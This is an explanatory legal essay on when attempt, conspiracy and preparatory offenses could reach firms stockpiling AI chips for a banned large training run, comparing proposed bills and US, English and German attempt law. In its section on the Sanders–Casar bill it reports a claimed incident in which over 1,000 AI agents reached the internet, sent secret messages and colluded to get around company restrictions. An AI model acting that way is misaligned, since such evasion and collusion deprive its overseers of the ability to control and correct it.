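# Attempt, conspiracy and preparatory offenses for stockpiling AI chips

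## From buying chips to training a model: the stages at which the law could step in

Most crimes consist of doing something harmful, but a smaller group, which lawyers call inchoate offenses, consists of moving toward another crime. A person can be guilty of an inchoate offense, such as attempted murder or conspiracy to rob a bank, even if the other crime never happens.

If a legislature made it a crime to train certain AI models, attempt, conspiracy and preparatory offenses would determine how early the police could act. Training a large model takes many specialized chips, and a developer may need months to buy, house and connect them. The training may then take only days, so a state that wanted to prevent it would want to act during the months of preparation. But most people who buy such chips have a lawful use for them, and a room full of chips looks much the same whatever its owner intends.

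### What a developer has to do

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions in parallel. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are the leading examples in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so developers join thousands of them into a cluster that works on a single training run. During the run, a program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error.

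Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses for its own model, is six operations per active parameter per token. A model with 100 billion active parameters would pass 10^25 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

Getting to that point involves five stages, though a developer can overlap them or change their order.

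Buying the chips is the most expensive stage. The H100, the industry's usual unit of comparison for AI chips, cost $34,000 when it came out in 2022, according to Epoch AI. At that price, 10,000 of them would have cost $340 million.

The buyer then needs a building and electricity. An accelerator at full load draws around 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. NVIDIA plans on 40,000 chips per 100 megawatts for its newest generation, Rubin. By these figures, a cluster of 10,000 chips needs 20 to 25 megawatts, a load most landlords would notice.

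The next stage is networking the chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, which requires much faster links than ordinary office equipment provides. A fast network is weak evidence that the owner intends to train a model, because NVIDIA markets the same 72-chip racks for both training and inference (running finished models for users).

Preparing data and code takes skilled labor but hardly any accelerators. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), the team that trained this French model used ordinary processors to turn its text into about 2.3 trillion tokens before the main computation began. This stage may be the most informative for a prosecutor, who can work out the size of the intended run from written plans for the model's parameter count and number of training tokens, but not from a purchase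 order for chips. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives the approximate number of operations in the run.

Operators start a training run with a command. They save the model's state during the run, so they can stop training and resume it later.

A developer can also skip most of these stages by renting chips from a cloud company, which has already bought, housed and connected them. The customer supplies the data, code and money. Any law aimed at stockpiles therefore has to account for offenders who never own a chip.

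### The target offense and the crimes that come before it

Suppose a statute makes it a crime to carry out a training run of more than 10^25 operations without authorization. This is the target offense, the completed crime for which a person prepares. The 10^25 threshold is stipulated, and it lies between two limits that have been proposed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty with a limit of 10^24. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a now-defunct bill in the U.S. Congress, drew the line at 10^26.

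A limit of 10^25 would cover a good deal of ordinary commercial work. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were at or above that limit, including GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25, though many of its estimates are rough. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about fifty times the limit. The secret offender discussed below could therefore exceed the limit without working at the frontier or having a frontier company's budget.

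Under this definition, the crime is complete when a training run passes 10^25 operations. Someone whose run has reached half that number has not yet committed it. Before the run passes the threshold, the state can act only on the basis of one of four other kinds of offense.

A person commits an attempt by acting with intent to commit the target offense and getting far enough toward it. Legal systems disagree about how far that is. The usual American test requires a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates the criminal purpose, while English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", which usually means getting further.

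A conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime. Some statutes also require an overt act, which is any step to carry out the plan, even one that is legal in itself. People can therefore be guilty of conspiracy before anyone has bought a chip, but a person who plans alone cannot be.

A preparatory offense is a separate crime of preparing to commit another crime, at a stage too early to count as an attempt. It exists only if a legislature creates it. Such a statute might forbid acquiring AI chips with intent to carry out an unauthorized training run. Prosecutors would still have to prove that intent, but they would no longer have to show how close the accused came to carrying out the run.

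A possession offense punishes holding a thing. Some versions apply only to people who hold it for a stated purpose, while others apply to anyone who holds more than a stated quantity or has no license. A quantity or license rule need not require proof of a plan to train a forbidden model, so it is easy to enforce but also puts lawful buyers at the most risk.

### How long a run takes

The time available to the authorities follows from a short calculation. A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it could do under ideal conditions. Its utilization is the share of that speed that a real training run achieves. The length of a run is then:

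time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilization, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, 10^25 operations require 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. That would take 1,000 chips 289 days, 10,000 chips 29 days and 100,000 chips 3 days.

The assumed speed is that of an H100. NVIDIA's specification lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, a common format in training, but that figure assumes a shortcut for data in which half the values are zero. Without the shortcut, the peak is 989 trillion, the value used in *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on Turkish legal language models.

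Newer chips are faster. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in its measurements of Blackwell hardware. For Rubin, which is now on sale, NVIDIA gives 4 × 10^15 at 16 bits and 17.5 × 10^15 at 8 bits. Epoch AI believes that major AI companies now widely use the 8-bit format in training, although it is less precise.

The 40% figure is realistic for a skilled team. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43% on H100 clusters, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). But the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% during steady running and 18% with restarts included, and the *Mecellem* team got about 20% on a public supercomputer in Spain, a rate at which a training run takes twice as long as it would at 40%.

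| Chip and conditions | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 20% utilization | 579 days | 58 days | 6 days |
| H100, 16-bit, 40% utilization | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| Blackwell, 16-bit, 40% utilization | 116 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| Rubin, 16-bit, 40% utilization | 72 days | 7 days | 17 hours |
| Rubin, 8-bit, 40% utilization | 17 days | 40 hours | 4 hours |

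The last row is probably optimistic, because real training runs seldom get the full benefit of a lower-precision format. Even so, among well-run clusters, those using the older H100 now give the authorities the most time to act.

Preparing for the training run can take longer than the run itself. In its estimate of the world's working AI hardware, Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts operating about one quarter after it is sold. With more than roughly 3,200 H100s at 40% utilization, the run is shorter than that quarter. Someone with 10,000 H100s would spend about three months preparing and one month committing the crime. With 100,000, the crime would take about three days. In that time, investigators would have to learn of the run, establish that it was training and would pass the limit, find a judge and reach the building. If they arrived too late, the owner could already have copied the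 file containing the trained model elsewhere.

This is a much stronger argument for acting before launch against large stockpiles than against small ones. A firm with 1,000 H100s needs most of a year to train a model, which leaves plenty of time to use the ordinary law of attempt if somebody notices. But noticing is difficult, since a purchase of that size hardly stands out.

### How ordinary a large purchase is

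In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, NVIDIA's data center revenue was $107.6 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. An order for 10,000 chips at the H100's launch price would be about 0.3% of the $107.6 billion. The largest cloud and internet firms accounted for $60.1 billion, and smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises for the other $47.5 billion, according to the summary of the company's filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). NVIDIA also competes with Google's TPUs, of which Google's partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

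The stock of chips in use is even larger. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. It estimated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in use worldwide at the end of 2025, and guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of them. So most AI hardware was outside the three companies that someone worried about dangerous training might think of first.

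Concentrated ownership makes an enforcement agency's job somewhat easier. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and an agency could keep in regular contact with five companies. However, the remaining 29% would come to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 400 separate stockpiles of 10,000.

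A single data center could also do the computation needed for the target offense. Epoch AI lists Meta's Prometheus site as having the equivalent of about 760,000 H100s in May 2026, enough to finish in around nine hours. A much less well-known campus at Sines in Portugal, with the equivalent of about 32,000, would need nine days.

A quantity of chips or computing power that looks suspicious today will look less so next year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. A statute with a fixed threshold would therefore cover more lawful owners every year unless someone kept revising it.

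### Five test buyers

Five invented cases show whom a given rule would catch. Four are buyers who each order 10,000 H100-class accelerators, so they can't be told apart by their hardware, and the fifth is a seller.

The secret planner is a firm whose directors have decided to carry out a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations without authorization. They buy the chips through a subsidiary and tell the landlord that the chips will serve a customer-support chatbot. The law's main task is to reach this firm before it launches the run. The evasion of American export controls suggests that buying at this scale in secret is possible. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

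A cloud company buys chips to rent them out and knows little about what its customers compute. It wants to buy as many as it can as quickly as possible, just as someone stockpiling chips for a crime would. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave had the equivalent of about 7,800 H100s at its site in Denton, Texas, in May 2025 and 130,000 in February 2026.

The university wants a shared machine for its scientists, and large machines of this kind already exist. The Swiss public research computer Alps has 10,752 NVIDIA Hopper chips in its main partition, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the Swiss project behind the Apertus language models received 9 million chip-hours over its lifetime, more than the 6.9 million that the target offense requires at 40% utilization. Those hours covered many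 separate jobs, so an investigator who had only the total could not tell whether any one run passed 10^25 operations. Smaller machines raise the same problem over a longer period. The French computer Jean Zay, with 1,456 H100s, offers researchers up to 12.75 million chip-hours a year.

The waiting firm has no present plan to break the law. It buys the chips, uses them for smaller lawful runs, and records in its board minutes that it will train a larger model if the legislature lifts the ban or if its rivals start to violate it. A firm waiting only for repeal intends nothing unlawful, because the run would then be legal. But a firm that would follow its rivals has what lawyers call conditional intent, since it intends to commit the target offense if they violate the ban. Whether conditional intent counts as intent affects attempt, conspiracy and every preparatory offense that requires purpose.

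The supplier sells the secret planner its chips and network equipment. The supplier's sales manager notices that the customer has ordered far more networking than a support chatbot needs, and that its engineers ask only about training. The manager suspects that the customer is planning the banned run, but asks nothing and ships the order. The supplier does not want the run to happen and earns the same profit whether or not it does.

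## What proposed AI bans say about preparation

Training a model above a certain size is not in itself a crime in the United States, Britain or the European Union. Legislators have proposed making it one, and researchers have drafted a treaty that would call for such laws, but none of these proposals had become law as of December 2026. They differ in how early they would apply: some would cover finished models, while others would cover a room full of chips or a building site before anyone had trained a model.

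### What is already law

The closest thing to a rule on preparation now in force is a reporting duty in the EU's AI Act. A developer who intends to put a general-purpose model on the European market must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that the model will pass them. The Act's preamble justifies this early notice on the grounds that training takes considerable planning, including reserving computing power, so developers know beforehand how large a run will be. A company with a firm plan for 3 × 10^25 operations may therefore have to notify the Commission before training starts. If it fails to do so, it risks a fine, but its directors don't face prison and it can still carry out the run.

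American export-control law makes some chip sales a crime. These offenses depend on where the chips go and who uses them, so an American firm that buys chips for its own training run in the United States normally commits none of them.

The three American bills discussed below were introduced in the Congress that ends on January 3, 2027. Any that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

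### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced this bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23 (S. 5493 in the Senate). According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined as any system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

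The bill would also temporarily halt the development of "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the hypothetical target offense. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it.

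The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, first described the bill in a September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They proposed up to 20 years in prison for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause, which suggested that the police could intervene before a violation was complete. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explains as forced dissolution.

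The word "attempts" matters there because American federal law has no general crime of attempt, so Congress has to add it to each offense separately. Conspiracy needs no such addition, because one general statute covers agreements to commit any federal crime. If a ban left out attempt, two directors who agreed on a forbidden run and took a step toward it could still face a conspiracy charge, but someone who planned the same run alone would probably have committed no crime until the run passed the limit.

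The meaning of "circumvent" is less clear. It could cover the secret planner, who buys chips through a subsidiary and lies to the landlord, but also a firm that openly designs a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations to stay below the limit, which most people would call compliance. A statute that used the word would need a definition that distinguishes the two.

The bill as introduced also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen described this prohibition in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026. The first characteristic is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to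 modify the system's own functions.

This prohibition applies to systems well short of superintelligence, but all four of its verbs take an AI system as their object. Someone who possesses 10,000 chips doesn't yet possess a system, and the sponsors' summary mentions no limit on buying chips or building data centers.

"Develop" and "fund" could still cover some of what happens before a run. An engineer who writes the training code is developing a system in the ordinary sense of the word, and an investor who pays for the chips is arguably funding one. But if the police stop the run before it starts, there is no system to test, so a prosecutor can't show that it displayed a forbidden trait. Nor can the prosecutor show a breach of the pause, because a run that never began has used no operations. After an early arrest, the prosecution would therefore need to charge an attempt or a conspiracy and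 rely on evidence of what the accused meant to build, such as written plans for the run.

The required mental state makes this harder. According to Reason, the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, a person is usually reckless when they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignore it. That standard suits a case where someone holds a finished model and ignores test results that suggest it has a forbidden trait, but it fits preparation badly because attempt and conspiracy generally require intent even when the completed crime doesn't. Covering recklessness would therefore widen the law's reach after a model exists but do little while people are still buying chips.

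Of the five test buyers, the lawful ones may be most at risk under these four verbs. The university could commit the offense if its scientists downloaded a model they knew might have a forbidden trait. The cloud company might "possess" a model that a customer keeps on its machines, depending on how courts read the word. The waiting firm's board minutes would not be an offense in themselves, but a model from one of its smaller runs might be. The supplier's sales would not be covered, because chips and networking equipment are not AI systems. The secret planner could not be charged with possession until it had trained a model.

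The future department's rules might do more to expose that firm. According to Roll Call, the rules would have to require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. An agency could then check whether a company had filed a plan while its chips were still arriving. A developer with 10,000 chips and no plan on file would have to explain what the chips were for, although the cloud company and the university could give an innocent explanation. The department doesn't exist yet, and its rules would partly determine whether failing to file is a crime and how early "before development" begins.

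### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar describe their 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but name no statute. The closest match is probably section 832 of the federal criminal code, which sets a maximum of 20 years for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program. The ordinary federal ban on taking part in developing an atomic weapon without authority carries a minimum of 25 years.

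Both of those nuclear laws expressly cover attempts and conspiracies. If the sponsors meant to compare the offenses as well as the sentences, the comparison supports adding the same language to their bill. Cappelletti reported that the 20-year maximum would apply only "in some cases", which suggests a range of penalties, but the September summary gave a single figure for everyone.

### Whether the bill punishes what AI might do

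Schlangen mainly objects in Reason that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. A precursor characteristic is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, but never defines it.

Schlangen notes that the press release accompanying the bill, written by its sponsors, described today's models as able to break into computers and to automate research toward smarter AI. The bill forbids both abilities. If the sponsors' description is right, the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies already have. Schlangen concedes that whether a given speed-up counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, and he cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period. But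 the bill covers a system that automates research whatever the speed-up.

The sponsors cite recent events to support their case. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described an incident in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. When discovery takes that long, a law that applied only after a system had done damage would often apply too late. The sponsors also argue that they are holding companies to their own promises, because Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they would stop or pause development if their safeguards could not keep up with a system.

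That answers the general objection well, since legislatures ban many dangerous things, such as homemade bombs, before anyone is hurt. It doesn't answer the narrower complaint about the wording. Most laws against preparation require proof that the accused meant to do something harmful. The reported text requires only that a system has a capacity and that its owner recklessly ignored the risk that it did. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of medical breakthroughs, but a hospital that used a general-purpose model might find that the same model could also automate AI research. Some people who share the sponsors' worry also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

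The sponsors may already be considering a narrower bill. Reason reported that in an interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the new Congress and thought it might attract Republicans. Such a bill would need the definition that S. 5493 lacks. It would also move further from hardware, because investigators can't tell from a chip purchase whether the owner will use the chips to automate AI research.

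A British proposal also uses the idea of precursors. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the bill aims to prohibit the development of superintelligence in the UK and to monitor and restrict its precursors. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that the bill would create new criminal offenses punishable by large fines or imprisonment. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law. Its drafters have less need to mention attempt than their American counterparts, because in England and Wales the crime of attempt automatically extends to almost every serious offense.

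### Limits on chips and buildings

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, would apply much earlier. It limits a training run to 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model to 10^23. Its most important rule for stockpiles would require states to gather every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor what the chips were doing.

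This is a very low limit. Two standard eight-chip servers would reach it and a third would exceed it. At the H100's launch price, 16 chips cost $544,000. At 40% utilization, they would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations and about 50 years to perform 10^25, so a single cluster just above the limit is no threat by itself. The limit is set so low because an offender could split a large stockpile into small ones. A hundred hidden rooms with 16 chips each could together perform 10^24 operations in 18 days, if the owner could connect them well enough to keep the same utilization.

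All four test buyers with 10,000 chips are hundreds of times over this limit, so the rule applies to them equally. The cloud company, the university and the waiting firm could keep their chips if they accepted monitoring, and nobody would have to decide whether the waiting firm's board minutes amounted to criminal intent. If the secret planner declared its chips, inspectors could see the training run. If it hid them, it would break the rule months before it was ready to train anything. Investigators would have to find the chips, but they wouldn't have to prove what the chips were for.

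The chip limit would require many people with no interest in large models to put their hardware under inspection, including small firms with three servers. Scher and colleagues think the strict rules are justified because superintelligence could cause human extinction, while humanity could probably survive many of the other harms people fear from AI, such as rapid automation or large cyberattacks. A reader who considers extinction very unlikely will find the limit hard to defend.

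A treaty binds governments, so a person who hid 20 chips would commit a crime only if national law made it one. Under the draft treaty, each state would prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction, but the draft doesn't specify what a prosecutor would have to prove against an individual. A national legislature could punish only owners who knowingly hid their chips, or also firms that lost track of what they owned. That choice would matter a great deal with a limit as low as 16 chips.

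Six months before S. 5493, Sanders proposed S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The moratorium would apply regardless of the builder's purpose, so a data center for a hospital's chatbot would be as unlawful as one for a forbidden training run.

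The bill's aims are also much wider than preventing a dangerous training run. The warnings in its findings, as summarized in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), include Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

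A construction ban is a poor way to catch people preparing the target offense. It would burden the cloud company most, because a firm that wants to keep adding chips eventually needs new buildings. The secret planner has leased its premises, and if the building was already a working data center, the firm has constructed nothing. Neither has an offender who rents chips from a cloud company. The ban would make large stockpiles rarer over time by slowing the growth of computing power in general, but it would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

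### A bill that names attempt and conspiracy

Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, S. 321, would ban trade in AI technology with China and joint AI research with Chinese institutions. It would not make a large training run inside the United States an offense.

Hawley's bill expressly covers people who willfully attempt or willfully conspire to break its trade ban. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, the same as in the Sanders and Casar proposal. "Willfully" usually means that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful, so the bill would protect an exporter who misunderstood the rules, and probably also a seller like the test supplier, who suspects something and doesn't ask. Existing export-control law uses nearly the same wording, so American prosecutors and judges have experience with it.

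| Proposal | Earliest act covered | Mental state required | Could acquiring chips alone be a crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5493 (Sanders and Casar) | Developing or funding a system with a precursor trait; the sponsors' September summary adds attempts | Recklessness is enough for some violations; an attempt would normally require intent | Only as an attempt or as part of a conspiracy |
| Draft treaty (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) | Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility | Left to national law | Yes, if national law made undeclared holdings a crime |
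| S. 4214 (Sanders) | Building a new data center | The builder's purpose is irrelevant | No |
| S. 321 (Hawley) | Agreeing or attempting to trade AI technology with China | Willfulness | Only as part of a plan for forbidden trade |

None of the four proposals makes it a crime to acquire chips with intent to carry out a forbidden training run. The treaty and the moratorium apply early but regardless of the owner's intent. S. 321 depends on intent but concerns trade with China. A clause like Hawley's in S. 5493 would be the simplest way to keep the sponsors' promise about attempts. It would let prosecutors charge a person who planned a forbidden run alone before the run began, if buying the chips, or a later step such as connecting them, had gone far enough to count as an attempt.

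## When preparation becomes an attempt

Legal systems mostly agree on the intent that an attempt requires but disagree on the conduct. For a forbidden training run, that disagreement could change when liability begins by months. On the same evidence, an American court might convict an organization secretly planning a run before it had switched on its cluster, while an English court might acquit it even just before the run began.

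The conduct tests are easier to compare when the accused's intent is clear. Suppose that attempting a run of 3 × 10^25 operations is a crime, and that an employee of the secret planner has given prosecutors the directors' signed plan for such a run.

### The American test

The substantial-step test comes from section 5.01 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), reprinted in Open Casebook's *MPC 5.01 Criminal Attempt*. The institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted the code in 1962 as a model for legislation. The code has no legal force of its own, but many states have copied its rule on attempt, and federal courts draw on it.

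The section gives seven examples of conduct that a judge may not reject as insufficient if it strongly corroborates the criminal purpose, including lying in wait for a victim and scouting the place where the crime is to happen. A prosecutor in a chip case would probably start with the two examples that concern materials. The first is possessing materials for the crime that are "specially designed for such unlawful use" or that "can serve no lawful purpose of the actor under the circumstances". The second is possessing, collecting or making materials at or near the intended scene of the crime, if doing so serves no lawful purpose of the actor.

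No manufacturer designs accelerators specially for forbidden runs, and almost any chip has a lawful use for somebody. The words "of the actor" are therefore important, because they make the Code's test whether this owner had a lawful use for these chips. The secret planner bought 10,000 of them for a single run and has no chatbot customers, so the Code's examples apply. If it had signed up real customers and planned to serve them with the same chips, the examples would no longer apply, but a court could still find a substantial step because the list isn't exhaustive.

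The Code's drafters meant to allow earlier arrests than the older tests did. According to *United States v. Jackson* (1977), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, they considered and rejected six approaches. Some of these measured how close the accused had come to completing the crime, and another required conduct that showed criminal purpose by itself. The drafters instead emphasized what the accused had already done over what remained to be done. A person can therefore be guilty of attempt with major steps still ahead, though the drafters also wanted to exclude "relatively remote preparatory acts".

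Federal courts apply much the same test wherever Congress has made it a crime to attempt a particular offense. The leading case is the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Mandujano* (1974). An undercover officer in a San Antonio bar asked Roy Mandujano for an ounce of heroin. Mandujano took $650 from him, left to see a supplier, and came back about an hour later with the money but no heroin. The court upheld his conviction for attempted distribution because asking for the money and taking it was a substantial step. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the supplier existed.

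In *Jackson*, a group of robbers drove to a Brooklyn bank on a Monday in June 1976 with sawed-off shotguns, handcuffs and masks. They looked inside, found too many customers and put the robbery off for a week. One of them was then arrested over another robbery and told the FBI about the plan. The other three returned the next Monday and drove around the bank until they noticed the agents, who stopped the car and found the guns. Nobody had entered the bank with a weapon on either day, but the Second Circuit upheld two convictions for attempted robbery against each of the three, one for each Monday. It held that either scouting the bank or having the weapons there could have been enough for an attempt.

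These cases suggest that American courts will treat quite early conduct as an attempt, but they are imperfect guides to a chip case. Selling an ounce of heroin in a bar is always illegal, and it is hard to imagine an innocent reason for having shotguns, handcuffs and masks outside a bank. A closer precedent is *United States v. Noreikis* (1973), which the Fifth Circuit discussed in *Mandujano*. The defendants had the chemicals needed to make the drug DMT, and the court held that this was already an attempt to manufacture it. But the combination of chemicals pointed to a particular drug, whereas a cluster of chips could train many lawful models. The *Noreikis* court also warned that obtaining the instrument of a crime might be preparation in one situation and an attempt in another.

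Some federal courts have stated the test more strictly. A later Fifth Circuit opinion restated a rule from *United States v. Oviedo* (1976) that the defendant's acts must mark the conduct as criminal without relying on the evidence of intent. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Attempt*, a model jury instruction for the western states, draws on cases requiring acts that unequivocally show the crime will happen unless independent circumstances interrupt it. Both formulas would help the secret planner early on, because its purchase looks criminal only to someone who has read the directors' plan.

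### From purchase to launch under the American test

A purchase order for 10,000 chips would not be enough by itself, since an honest cloud company's order would look the same. If the directors' plan were also in evidence, a court that followed the Code's examples closely could find that the purchase was a substantial step, though a court that followed *Oviedo* probably would not.

The lease is weak evidence of an attempt, because every large owner of chips needs a building. The lie to the landlord is stronger evidence, since it helps to show that the firm had something to hide. The example about materials kept at the scene of the intended crime fits best once the chips are in the building and connected.

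The code may be the deciding evidence. A configuration file contains the settings for a particular run, and one that specifies 3 × 10^25 operations is the closest thing in the project to an item "specially designed" for the crime. The file alone would be weak evidence, because a researcher can write one in an afternoon to estimate costs. It would be much stronger evidence on a finished cluster that could carry out the run. American liability would therefore probably begin when the firm had connected its chips and prepared a run of illegal size on them, perhaps days or weeks before launch. An arrest at the time of purchase would be possible but risky.

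Prosecutors could also present the stages together. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, jurors don't have to agree on which act was the substantial step, so one juror could rely on the network and another on the configuration file.

### The English test

The English test, set by the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, is whether the act was "more than merely preparatory". The judge decides whether the evidence could support that finding, and the jury decides whether to make it. The Act also abolished the old common-law offense of "procuring materials for crime", which would have fitted the purchase of chips most closely.

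Three decisions of the Court of Appeal show how late an attempt can begin. In *R v Gullefer* (1990), a man who had bet £18 on a greyhound race climbed onto the track fence and waved his arms to distract the dogs. He hoped the officials would declare "no race", which would have entitled him to his stake back. The court held that he had not yet embarked on the theft, because he would still have had to go to the bookmaker and ask for the money.

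In *Regina v Campbell* (1991), the police arrested a man within a yard of a post office. He was carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note for the cashier, and he admitted he had meant to rob the post office. The court quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not gone in.

*R v Geddes* (1996) is the most criticized of the three. A man entered a school with a large kitchen knife, rope and masking tape and positioned himself in a lavatory cubicle. He intended to capture a boy, but he never spoke to or approached a pupil. The court quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment, reasoning that he had only got ready to try.

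The Law Commission, which advises on the reform of English law, thought *Geddes* was wrong. Its *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009) gives the example of a man who creeps up behind his victim and takes his hands out of his pockets to strangle him. Under the *Geddes* approach, the man would not be guilty of attempted murder if a police officer seized his hands at that moment. The Commission preferred a line of cases that treats earlier acts as attempts if they are part of carrying out the plan. Even on that view, buying a knife and storing it for use some days later is not an attempt.

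The Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland later took a middle position in *The Queen v Michael Anthony Stone* (2011). The judges applied the same statutory words to a man who went to the Northern Irish parliament to kill two politicians. He reached the entrance hall and lit the fuse of a bomb meant as a diversion before security guards overpowered him. The judges said that an attempt need not be the last act before the crime. Lighting the fuse was part of carrying out the plan, even though he had not reached either politician. They did not say whether he would have been guilty a minute earlier.

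Under these authorities, buying, housing and connecting chips would all be merely preparatory. Writing the code probably would be too, even with the directors' plan in evidence. Clear proof of intent can help a court classify an act, but it cannot turn mere preparation into an attempt, according to a New Zealand ruling quoted in an update to a criminal law textbook (Oxford University Press, 2018).

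Under English law, an attempt would therefore probably begin when someone started the run. A prosecutor might argue that it began earlier, during the final start-up sequence, when engineers load the model onto the chips and check that the chips are working together, and might compare that sequence to Stone's fuse. If the engineers had scheduled the run to start automatically at midnight, they would have nothing left to do, and a court would have good reason to find an attempt from the moment they scheduled it.

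The Law Commission suggests that English judges may treat earlier steps as an attempt when the crime is more serious. If they thought that a forbidden run could endanger millions of people, they might count a finished cluster with the code already loaded. But the more the threshold depends on a judge's estimate of the danger, the harder it is for a firm to know when its preparations become an attempt, and experts disagree widely about how dangerous any particular run is.

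### The German test

Under section 22 of the German Criminal Code, a person attempts an offense by directly setting about it, according to that person's own idea of the crime. The court therefore takes the sequence of steps from the accused's plan and decides how far the accused had got. German courts treat the attempt as beginning when the person has decided to start the crime now and is doing something that will lead into it without further significant steps.

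The secret planner would schedule months of installation and testing between buying the chips and the launch. So buying the chips is clearly preparation in German law, and connecting them almost certainly is too. Liability would begin with the launch or immediately before it, much as in England.

German law also limits which attempts are punishable. An attempt is automatically punishable only if the completed crime carries a minimum sentence of at least one year. For lesser crimes, the statute must say that attempts are punishable, so a stockpiling ban that set only a maximum sentence would need a clause on attempt.

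| Stage, if intent is proved | United States | England and Wales | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the chips | Possible if the buyer has no lawful use for them | No | No |
| Leasing a building | Unlikely to be enough alone | No | No |
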